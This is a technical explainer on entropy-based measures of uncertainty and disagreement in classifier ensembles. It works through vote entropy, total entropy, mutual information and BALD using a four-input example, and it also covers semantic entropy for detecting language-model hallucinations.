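# Entropy as a measure of uncertainty and disagreement in an ensemble of classifiers

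## Background: several predictions for one input, and what entropy measures

An ensemble of classifiers is a group of trained models that each predict which of a fixed set of classes the same input belongs to. The models differ somewhat, so their predictions do too, and the spread among them provides information that one model's output lacks. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its outcomes, and it can reduce these predictions to a single number in several ways. We can take the entropy of the models' votes, the entropy of their averaged prediction, or the average of the entropies of their individual predictions. Subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives a fourth quantity, the mutual information, which grows as the predictions move apart. Engineers use these numbers to decide which inputs to refer to a human, which unlabelled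 examples are worth labelling, and which inputs look unlike the training data.

### What a classifier outputs

A probabilistic classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, and returns a list p = (p₁, …, p_K) of K non-negative numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for uncertainty methods, treats this list as an approximation to the true class probabilities at x. These are roughly the proportions in which the classes would occur among infinitely many cases with exactly the same input x. Their existence is an assumption, and nobody observes them directly. A data set usually has one label per input.

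The uncertainty measures discussed here are pointwise, meaning they give one number for each input. Accuracy is an average over a whole test set, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time may still be close to guessing on a particular input. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a medical test. The patient wants to know how reliable her own result is, and she can't determine that from the test's average reliability alone.

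### Where the members come from

Each classifier in an ensemble is a member, and M is the number of members. The averaged prediction is the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, class by class:

p̄ = (1/M) (p⁽¹⁾ + … + p⁽ᴹ⁾)

The simplest way to get several ensemble members is to train the same neural network several times. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random weights, train it on the examples in a different random order, and change nothing else. These two differences are enough to produce different networks, because the training loss has many local minima and different starts lead to different ones. They recommend M = 5 networks as a default. An ensemble of M networks requires M times the computation and storage of one. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy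 deep learning*, a survey of the field, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report diminishing returns beyond five networks.

An older method, bagging, varies the data instead. Each member trains on its own sample of N draws with replacement from a training set of N examples, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) as N grows, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging suits models that would otherwise be identical each time they are trained. Neural networks already vary between training runs and tend to benefit from more data, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

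Both methods require M training runs, while Monte Carlo dropout needs only one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's internal units at each step. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at test time as well. The same input goes through the network several times with different units switched off, so each pass yields a slightly different prediction. But the passes share nearly all their weights. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, they stay close to a single solution and tend to understate the uncertainty, particularly on inputs far from the training data.

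The fourth route is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's possible weights, and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the training data, which gives a posterior. Each draw of weights from the posterior is a member, so the ensemble has a definite meaning as a set of samples from a stated belief about which network is right. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a sizable network. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, comes closest but takes a great deal of computation. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and takes less computation, but the usual versions cover only the neighbourhood of one solution.

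These methods overlap. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, can be interpreted as both approximate Bayesian inference and an ensemble with shared weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider the ensemble interpretation more plausible when the engineer sets the dropout rate without using the data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior would have to depend on the data.

### Entropy and its relatives

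Claude Shannon introduced entropy into the study of communication in 1948. For a distribution p over K classes it is

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K),

where a class with probability 0 contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, a word that Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credits to J. W. Tukey. Natural logarithms give nats instead, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.

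Shannon showed that, up to the choice of unit, the entropy formula is the only one that meets three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with the number of outcomes. If a choice happens in two stages, the uncertainties of the stages should add up, each weighted by how often the stage occurs. For example, a choice among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be made by first tossing a fair coin between the first outcome and the other two (1 bit), and then, half of the time, choosing between the remaining two at odds of 2 to 1 (0.918 bits). The total is 1 + 0.918/2 = 1.459 bits, the same as applying the formula directly to the three probabilities. Shannon did not rely much on this uniqueness theorem, and thought that the definition was really justified by its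 consequences.

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K classes are equally likely. That maximum is 1 bit for two classes and just under 10 bits for a thousand. With two classes, entropy changes slowly when the probabilities are near one half and quickly when one of them is near 1. A prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, a prediction of 0.7 has 0.881 bits, and a prediction of 0.9 has 0.469 bits.

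Entropy does not depend on the class labels. With two classes, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 for class 1 both have an entropy of 0.469 bits, although they contradict each other. The contradiction is not visible from these two entropies alone, but the average of the two predictions is 0.5, which has a higher entropy of 1 bit.

That increase is an instance of concavity. For any two distributions p and q and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

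H(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≥ λH(p) + (1 − λ)H(q).

The entropy of a mixture of distributions is never lower than the average of their entropies. This is because entropy is a sum of terms of the form −t log₂ t, and this function is concave. Its second derivative, −1/(t ln 2), is negative for every positive t, so any chord lies below the graph.

Jensen's inequality extends the statement from two distributions to any number of them, and to concave functions generally. In words, the average of the function's values is at most the function's value at the average. In symbols, for a concave function f and a random quantity X,

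E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]),

where E stands for the average over X. Entropy is strictly concave, so for entropy the two sides are equal only if X does not vary at all.

One more tool compares two distributions directly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p is

D(p‖q) = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K log₂(p_K/q_K),

and it is infinite if q gives probability 0 to something that p considers possible. It has a concrete meaning for classifiers. Suppose the labels at some input follow p while a classifier predicts q, and score the classifier by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. The expected loss is then H(p) + D(p‖q). No prediction can avoid the first term. The second is the extra cost of predicting q when the truth is p.

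The divergence D(p‖q) is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, −D(p‖q), which is the average of log₂(qₖ/pₖ) under p, is at most the logarithm of the average of qₖ/pₖ. That average is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Their order matters, so the divergence is not a distance. For example, it is 0.737 bits when the true probability is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.9, but 0.531 bits when these values are swapped. If q is uniform, D(p‖q) equals log₂ K − H(p), so entropy also measures how close p is to uniform.

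### Two coins

Suppose there are two coins. The first is known to be fair. The second comes from a workshop that makes coins of every possible bias equally often, and nobody has tossed it yet. For both coins, the probability of heads is 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit. If each coin then lands heads once, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 for the fair coin but rises to 2/3 for the second. If the second coin lands heads in 90 of its first 100 tosses, the probability is about 0.89.

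The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric because it concerns the outcome and remains even when the true probabilities are known. The second coin adds epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true probabilities and can be reduced by further tosses. It also has aleatoric uncertainty, since even someone who learned that its bias was exactly 0.9 could not be sure how the next toss would fall. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a similar pair of coins to show that the difference between the two coins disappears when one averages over the possible biases. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is widely used in machine learning, although Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and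 Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that it is too simple for the purposes researchers use it for.

A second-order distribution distinguishes the two coins, which a single probability cannot do. It is a probability distribution over the possible values of the class probabilities. For the fair coin, all of its weight is on 1/2, and for the workshop coin, the weight is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K classes, it is a distribution over lists (p₁, …, p_K). In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) treat one of these lists as the true one, and a more concentrated second-order distribution means the learner is more certain which one it is.

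Researchers usually treat an ensemble's M predictions as a sample from a second-order distribution that nobody can write down in full. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) even uses one symbol for both the distribution and the finite set that approximates it. Ensembles are not the only source of second-order distributions. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) also lists evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs the parameters of such a distribution. For ensembles, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) reason in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* that there is apparently little doubt about which hypothesis is best if all members predict much the same, and a lot if their predictions vary widely. Because training each member takes compute, M is usually only between five and ten, and Wimmer and colleagues call the resulting approximation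 rather coarse.

### Four inputs

In this example, an ensemble of four members classifies four inputs, labelled A to D, into two classes. The table gives the probability that each member assigns to class 1 for each input. The remaining probability goes to class 0.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
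| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Which input the ensemble is least sure about depends on how we measure uncertainty. If we count votes, A is the least uncertain, since all four members prefer class 1, while B, C and D each split two against two. If we average the members' predictions, B and C tie as the most uncertain, because the average is exactly one half in both. If we look at how doubtful the individual members are, B is the most uncertain, with A close behind, and C is the least, since every member there is almost certain. The members disagree with one another most on C, by a wide margin. D doesn't fit any of these descriptions well, because two members are nearly certain of class 1 and the other two lean slightly against it.

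*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, describes the contrast between B and C for any number of classes. The members may all give every class the same probability, or they may divide equally among the classes, each giving one class all the probability. The averaged prediction is uniform in both cases, and someone who has to name a class is right to be unsure. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede, the source of the uncertainty may not matter to that person. It starts to matter when there is another option, such as declining to predict or collecting more data. At C, the true probability cannot be near both 0.01 and 0.99, so at least two members are badly wrong, and more labelled examples of that kind might show which. At B, the members give probabilities near 0.5. If those are right, more examples will not help.

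## The entropy of the votes and the entropy of the averaged prediction

Vote entropy and total entropy are the simplest ways to reduce an ensemble's predictions to one number, and neither of them distinguishes B from C. For vote entropy, each member votes for its top class, the class to which it gives the highest probability. If Vₖ is the number of votes for class k, the vote entropy is the entropy of the vote shares:

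H_vote = −[(V₁/M) log₂(V₁/M) + … + (V_K/M) log₂(V_K/M)].

Total entropy, which many papers call predictive entropy, is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

H(p̄) = −(p̄₁ log₂ p̄₁ + … + p̄_K log₂ p̄_K).

Both formulas average the members' predictions and then take the entropy of the result. The only difference is that vote entropy first rounds each member's prediction, giving probability 1 to the top class and 0 to the rest.

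Rounding changes the largest value the entropy can take. Total entropy can reach log₂ K with any number of members. The votes of M members can fall on at most M classes, and there are only K classes to vote for, so vote entropy can't exceed log₂ min(M, K). With five members and a thousand classes, the limits are 9.97 bits for total entropy and 2.32 bits for vote entropy. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, therefore divide by the limit,

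D = H_vote / log₂ min(M, K),

which gives a number between 0 and 1. An ensemble can't always reach 1. Five members choosing between two classes can at best split three to two, and then D is 0.971.

For a fixed ensemble and a fixed set of classes, this normalisation multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect which inputs rank as most uncertain, but it matters when someone copies a threshold from one program to another. Mergard and Herde's *Source code for skactiveml.pool._query_by_committee*, part of a Python library for choosing which examples to label, omits the normalisation and uses natural logarithms. An even split between two classes scores 0.693 there and 1 under the formula above.

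### Three things the same phrase can mean

"The entropy of the ensemble's output distribution" could refer to the entropy of the vote histogram or of the averaged prediction, and the two can differ a lot, as A and D will show. Even the name "vote entropy" is ambiguous. *Optimizing spectroscopic follow-up strategies for supernova photometric classification with active learning* (2018) uses it for the entropy of the averaged probabilities, then approximates that entropy with hard votes.

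The phrase could also refer to the entropy of the second-order distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. An ensemble puts weight 1/M on each member's list. If the M lists are all different, the entropy of this distribution is log₂ M, however close together the lists are. Four members that predict 0.550, 0.551, 0.552 and 0.553 have an entropy of 2 bits, the same as four members that predict 0.01, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.99. At each of the inputs A to D, the members form two identical pairs, so this entropy is 1 bit at all four. Because it depends only on how many members coincide exactly, it isn't a useful measure of uncertainty or disagreement.

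We could instead treat the second-order distribution as continuous, with a density f, and compute the differential entropy −∫ f(p) log₂ f(p) dp. This does respond to how spread out the predictions are, but it can be negative and it depends on the scale used for the probabilities. For a density that is uniform over an interval of width w, it equals log₂ w, which is negative whenever w is less than 1. For the workshop coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the differential entropy is 0, and with two classes every other density has a negative one. If we know only that a coin's bias lies between 0.45 and 0.55, we get −3.32 bits. We get the same for a bias between 0.85 and 0.95, although in that case we know which side to bet on. If we write the probabilities as percentages, the width becomes 10 and the differential entropy becomes +3.32 bits.

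The entropy of the posterior over a model's parameters has similar problems. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to choose the examples whose labels would reduce this entropy the most. They point out that it is hard to estimate from samples without bias and poorly defined for models with infinitely many parameters. They therefore rewrote the expected reduction in terms of entropies of the predicted label, which gives the mutual information.

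### The four inputs again

The first two readings give these values for the four inputs:

| Input | Votes for class 1 | Vote entropy | Averaged prediction for class 1 | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.984 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| D | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.720 | 0.855 |

At A, total entropy is higher than vote entropy by almost a full bit. At D, vote entropy is higher, because the two members that vote for class 0 barely favor it, while the two that vote for class 1 are nearly certain. So neither quantity is a bound on the other. With more classes, the gap at inputs like A can be wider. If every member gives three classes the probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the vote is unanimous, so vote entropy is 0 while total entropy is 1.58 bits.

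The two numbers answer different questions. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan describe the share of votes for a class as a Monte Carlo estimate, that is, an estimate from random samples. It estimates the probability that a model drawn from the posterior would choose that class. The averaged prediction estimates the probability that the label will be that class. At A, we can be fairly confident about what another model would choose and still have little idea what the label will be. (With only four members, both estimates are rough.)

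B and C get identical scores on both measures, although the members nearly agree at B and flatly contradict each other at C.

### Query by committee and the coloured coins

Vote entropy comes from active learning, where the learner chooses which unlabelled examples a human should label. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee. In Settles's description (*Active Learning Literature Survey*, 2009), the learner maintains a committee of models that all fit the labels so far and asks for a label where they disagree most. The original theory assumed noise-free labels, so a single label eliminates every model that contradicts it. If the models split evenly on an example, either label eliminates about half of them. Freund and colleagues later analysed a version with two models and proved that, under some assumptions, it needs exponentially fewer labels than random selection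 to reach a given accuracy.

When labels are noisy, a single label can no longer rule out a model, only make it less likely. Dagan and Engelson extended query by committee to this case in 1995 and proposed vote entropy as the measure of disagreement. In their later and fuller paper, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan defend it with an example in which a machine flips coins of several colours, and each colour has its own unknown probability of heads. The learner has to predict the flips and must pay to see an outcome. Four committee members estimate the probability of heads for each colour, and the red and blue coins are our inputs A and B. The table below gives their comparison and adds the last column.

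| Coin | Members' probabilities of heads | Vote entropy | Average member entropy | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (A) | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Blue (B) | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The average member entropy is almost the same for red and blue. But all four members predict heads for red, so collecting more red flips is unlikely to change the prediction, while for blue the members disagree about which side is more likely. Green has the lowest average member entropy, even though one member predicts tails. High entropy alone is no reason to collect more data, since a learner with the correct probability of heads for a coin, 0.55, will still be wrong 45% of the time however many more flips it is given.

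This is a good argument against average member entropy, which contains no information about disagreement because entropy ignores the class labels. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan also reject the entropy of the averaged probabilities. They want to find examples where the parameter estimates are uncertain and that uncertainty affects the predicted class, and in their view averaging does not identify these examples. In the last column, total entropy ranks the coins in the same order as average member entropy, which supports their view.

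The example would show a greater weakness of vote entropy if it included a coin like C. That coin would tie with the blue coin at 1 bit, but flipping it would give much more information about which members are right. If it lands heads, the odds in favour of the members at 0.99 over those at 0.01 rise by a factor of 99. One flip of the blue coin shifts the corresponding odds by a factor of only 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2.

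Argamon-Engelson and Dagan tested their method on part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The committee's members were hidden Markov models, which assume that a chain of unobserved tags generates the words. The committee started from 1,000 labelled words and went through a corpus of a million words, requesting labels where its members disagreed. For whole sentences, they averaged the vote entropies of the individual words, because a sentence has far too many possible tag sequences for a few members' votes to cover.

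A tagger that learned from every sentence in turn needed 98,000 labelled ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy on ambiguous words, while the committee methods needed between 18,000 and 25,000. Normalised vote entropy was also higher on average for words that the tagger got wrong (0.66) than for words that it got right (0.25).

These are large reductions in labelling, but the baseline was labelling everything, so they are evidence for selecting by disagreement in general rather than for vote entropy in particular. The simplest variant, which requested a label whenever its two members disagreed, did about as well as the more elaborate ones. Settles also reports that committees of two or three members work well in practice.

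McCallum and Nigam, however, found that for classifying text documents, selecting examples one at a time by vote entropy did worse than labelling everything. They had more success with the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each member's prediction to the averaged one, which is another way to write the mutual information. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan suspect that the problem was the number of unrepresentative documents. McCallum and Nigam changed the disagreement measure and also favoured typical documents, so we can't tell from their result which change mattered. In Mergard and Herde's code, the divergence is now the default and vote entropy is an option.

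### What votes discard and what they keep

The most obvious loss is confidence, because a member at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99. A split among members that are all close to 0.5 therefore looks as serious as a split among members that are all nearly certain. This matters most where the labels are noisy. Houlsby and colleagues, who object that the vote criterion "discards confidence in the predictions", compared active learning methods on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points on the decision boundary, and query by committee did poorly. Near such points, the members' probabilities are close to one half, so small differences can divide the vote, as at B. Selecting by total entropy failed on the same data, because total entropy is high wherever labels are noisy, whether or not the members agree. On other data sets, selecting by votes was often only slightly worse than selecting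 by mutual information.

Vote entropy also jumps when a member's probability crosses 0.5. If one of the members at A moves from 0.55 to 0.49, the vote goes from unanimous to three against one, and vote entropy rises from 0 to 0.811 bits. Total entropy barely changes, from 0.984 to 0.990. If the member moves from 0.55 to 0.95 instead, a much larger change, vote entropy stays at 0.

The entropy of the votes also takes few values. Four members choosing between two classes can split 4-0, 3-1 or 2-2, which gives entropies of 0, 0.811 and 1 bit. Five members give at most seven different values, no matter how many classes there are. Most inputs will therefore tie with many others, and in either ensemble a threshold of 0.3 will select the same inputs as a threshold of 0.7.

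Another weakness is that near-copies of a model get extra votes. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), which still uses vote entropy to choose examples, warns that duplicate models can inflate it. If three members vote one way and one votes the other, adding two copies of the dissenter raises vote entropy from 0.811 to 1, even though the copies add no new information. The averaged prediction has the same problem because it also weights every member equally.

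Vote entropy reflects only whether the members would decide differently, and it is 0 exactly when they all choose the same class. If a prediction is used only to pick the most probable class, a unanimous vote means that it makes no difference which member we use, although they might all be wrong. This matters when deciding whether to abstain.

Votes also don't require probabilities. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan allow any score that ranks the classes, so a committee can include models whose outputs are unreliable as probabilities. If correcting a network's overconfidence leaves its ranking of the classes unchanged, the correction changes the total entropy but not the votes.

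### When the measures coincide

Suppose we replace the prediction of each member m with a list that has a 1 for its top class c_m and a 0 everywhere else, with ties broken by some fixed rule. Vote entropy, total entropy and mutual information are then all equal, so we don't have to choose between them.

1. The average of the new lists gives class k the number of members with c_m = k, divided by M. This is Vₖ/M, the vote share, so the total entropy of the new ensemble is the vote entropy.
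2. Each new list has all of its probability on one class, so its entropy is 0. The average member entropy is therefore 0 too.
3. Mutual information is total entropy minus average member entropy, which is now the vote entropy minus 0.

For classifiers that output only a class and no probabilities, the vote entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the mutual information are equal. For other classifiers, vote entropy is the mutual information of the ensemble after each prediction is rounded to 0 or 1, as if every member were certain. How well it reflects the real disagreement depends on how much the rounding changes the predictions. Rounding moves each prediction by 0.01 at C and by 0.45 at B. After rounding, B, C and D all have two members at 0 and two at 1, so their vote entropy is the same.

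### Semantic entropy: votes from a single model

Language models answer in free text, so there is no fixed list of classes, and two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to the same question and group two answers together if a second language model judges that each implies the other. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups. A simpler, discrete version just counts the answers in each group. On average over 30 combinations of model and task, with ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly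 chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

The discrete version has the same formula as vote entropy, with answers as votes and meanings as classes, but all the votes come from one model, sampled with different random seeds. As the number of samples grows, the result approaches the entropy of that model's distribution over meanings, which in an ensemble would be the entropy of a single member. It can be high even when every other model would give exactly the same probabilities, and it can be 0 when other models assign probability 1 to a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and they state that their method doesn't address errors a model makes consistently.

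Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed that this second limitation is serious. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which divides semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, notes that the score is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Semantic entropy was about twice as high for wrong answers as for correct ones, but close to zero for both, because models have learned the misconceptions and repeat them confidently. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the discrete version also underestimates the true semantic entropy when there are few samples, and that a corrected estimator was more accurate with ten samples.

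Sampling can still reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters answers a multiple-choice question with "D", and the entropy of its output probabilities is 0.000 bits. Five sampled answers are D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits, high enough to pass the question to a larger model, which answers correctly. But the two numbers seem unlikely to describe the same distribution, because a model that is practically certain of D would almost never give three other answers in five tries. Presumably the sampling settings were different, in which case the measured spread depends partly on those settings.

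*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) starts from a score similar to semantic entropy, the average dissimilarity among one model's answers. It adds a term for disagreement between models, which grows when other models' answers differ from that model's answers by more than its own answers differ from one another. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the main experiments, which used five smaller models, two answers from each model did better on average than ten answers from one, so the gain doesn't require more sampling. The added term was most informative where the model's own answers agreed, which is where semantic entropy fails. It was less informative for tasks such as summarisation, where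 many different answers are acceptable. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data may make the same mistakes.

*CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the models' average semantic entropy to the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each model's distribution over meanings to the averaged distribution. If all models have equal weight, this sum is the total entropy of the averaged distribution over meanings, although the paper presents it as a new measure. On 200 trivia questions with three models, the sum had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.687 for average semantic entropy alone. With two models the gain was small, from 0.670 to 0.683. In both cases, using the sum to refuse the most uncertain questions left a set of answers no more accurate than using semantic entropy did.

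## Splitting total entropy into average member entropy and mutual information

Total entropy is 1 bit both at B, where all members are unsure, and at C, where they are nearly certain but contradict one another. We can separate the two cases by splitting total entropy into a part that comes from the members' own doubt and a part that comes from their disagreement:

total entropy = average member entropy + mutual information.

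Mutual information, defined so far as total entropy minus average member entropy, also has a direct interpretation that explains why it can't be negative and how large it can get.

### Deriving the split

Suppose we pick a member Z uniformly at random from the M members, then draw a label Y from that member's prediction. The probability of picking member m and then drawing class k is pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾/M. Summing over the members gives p̄ₖ, so Y on its own follows the averaged prediction.

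The mutual information between Y and Z compares these joint probabilities with the ones we would get if the label had nothing to do with the member, which are p̄ₖ/M:

I(Y; Z) = Σₘ Σₖ (pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾/M) log₂[(pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾/M) / (p̄ₖ/M)].

1. The two factors 1/M inside the logarithm cancel. This leaves (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ log₂(pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾/p̄ₖ), which is the average over the members of the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p⁽ᵐ⁾‖p̄).
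2. The logarithm of the ratio is log₂ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ − log₂ p̄ₖ. The first part sums to minus the average member entropy.
3. In the second part, log₂ p̄ₖ is the same for every member, so we can average the probabilities in front of it first. The result is −Σₖ p̄ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ, the total entropy.

Therefore

I(Y; Z) = H(p̄) − (1/M) [H(p⁽¹⁾) + … + H(p⁽ᴹ⁾)].

This holds exactly for any list of predictions, however the members were trained and however bad they are.

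Step 1 shows that mutual information is an average of non-negative divergences, so it is never negative. It is zero only if every member's prediction equals the averaged prediction, which means that all members agree exactly.

Average member entropy is never negative, so mutual information can't exceed total entropy, which is at most log₂ K. It equals total entropy only when every member gives all its probability to one class, as with pure votes. Mutual information also can't exceed log₂ M, where M is the number of members. The averaged prediction gives every class at least 1/M of the probability that any single member gives it, so the ratio pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾/p̄ₖ is at most M, and each divergence is at most log₂ M. An ensemble reaches this limit only if no two members give any probability to the same class.

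If the averaged prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, total entropy is 0.081 bits, and mutual information can't be larger than that. With many classes and few members, log₂ M is the tighter limit, as it was for vote entropy. If five members have a uniform averaged prediction over a thousand classes, average member entropy is at least three quarters of total entropy.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

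The average of the divergences D(p⁽ᵐ⁾‖p̄) also has a name in statistics, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces it to two origins. Lin named it in 1991, first for two distributions and then for any number of them. Sibson had arrived at the same formula in 1969 by asking which single distribution c is closest to a given set, where closeness is the average of D(p⁽ᵐ⁾‖c). The answer is the averaged prediction, because

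(1/M) Σₘ D(p⁽ᵐ⁾‖c) = I(Y; Z) + D(p̄‖c),

and the last term is zero only when c = p̄. Since D(p⁽ᵐ⁾‖c) is the extra log loss of predicting c when member m has the true probabilities, mutual information is also the expected regret, in log loss, of using the averaged prediction when one of the members is right and we don't know which.

For two distributions the divergence is at most 1 bit, and its square root is a metric. The divergence itself is not a metric, although *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Melville, Yang and colleagues, 2005) describes it as one. For example, the divergence between predictions of 0 and 1 for class 1 is 1 bit, but each is only 0.311 bits from a prediction of 0.5. These two smaller divergences add up to less than 1 bit, which violates the triangle inequality.

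### The four inputs, completed

| Input | Vote entropy | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.002 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| D | 1 | 0.855 | 0.537 | 0.319 |

B and C tied on both earlier measures, but disagreement accounts for less than 1% of the total entropy at B and 92% at C. D has the lowest total entropy of the four but the second-highest mutual information, so someone who checks inputs from highest to lowest total entropy would get to it last.

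A and B have similar mutual information, although the members vote unanimously at A and split evenly at B. Mutual information depends on how far apart the members' probabilities are, not on whether they fall on both sides of 0.5.

### What we would learn about the members from a label

The formula for mutual information treats the label and the member symmetrically, so we can also read it as information about the member. Suppose exactly one of the four members has the true probabilities, and each is equally likely to be the one. Our uncertainty about which member is right is then 2 bits. If we learn that the label at C is class 1, Bayes' rule makes each member's new probability proportional to the probability it gave to class 1. Members 3 and 4 rise from 0.25 to 0.495 each, and members 1 and 2 fall to 0.005 each. The uncertainty about the member drops to 1.081 bits, a decrease of 0.919 bits,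 which is the mutual information at C. A label of class 0 would have led to the same decrease. Most of the remaining uncertainty is between members 3 and 4, which a label at C can't distinguish because they make the same prediction there. At B, the decrease is only 0.007 bits.

In 1956, Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much its result would reduce the entropy of the unknown parameters, averaged over the possible results. MacKay applied this to active learning in 1992. Most people now use a rule from Houlsby and colleagues called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which requests the label of the input with the highest mutual information.

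Their rewriting of Lindley's quantity in terms of label entropies also saves a lot of computation, because it needs only one posterior, whereas Lindley's form needs a new one for every combination of candidate input and possible label. It also shows that the rule selects inputs where total entropy is high but the individual models are confident, as at C. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses BALD to choose galaxies for labelling, describes this as "confident disagreement" between possible models.

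Total entropy alone is enough for some problems. In regression with the same amount of noise everywhere, the average entropy given the parameters is the same for every input, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. In classification, this average differs from input to input, which is why total entropy did so poorly on Houlsby and colleagues' noisy data.

BALD and vote entropy can also favour different examples for labelling. In Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's coin example, vote entropy favours the blue coin (B) over the green one, but BALD would flip the green coin because its mutual information is 0.123 bits, compared with 0.007 for the blue one. We would learn more about the members from flipping the green coin, but three of the four already predict heads, so the flip may well not change the prediction. The better choice depends on whether we want good probabilities or just the right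 class. Melville and colleagues found the same trade-off. In earlier work, selecting examples by Jensen-Shannon divergence had improved classification accuracy less than selecting those with a small gap between the two most probable classes, but the divergence did better when they measured the quality of the probabilities.

Information about the members may be useless for the predictions that someone needs. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, prove this for a model of a function on the real line when only the function's values between 0 and 1 matter. Measurements at more and more distant, widely spaced points provide unlimited information about the function as a whole and, in the limit, none about the part that matters. They also found that BALD's accuracy fell as the pool of unlabelled inputs grew from 100 to 100,000, because a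 bigger pool contains more unusual inputs and BALD tends to pick them. Their alternative scores an input by how much its label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label of another input, drawn at random from the kind of inputs the model will be used on.

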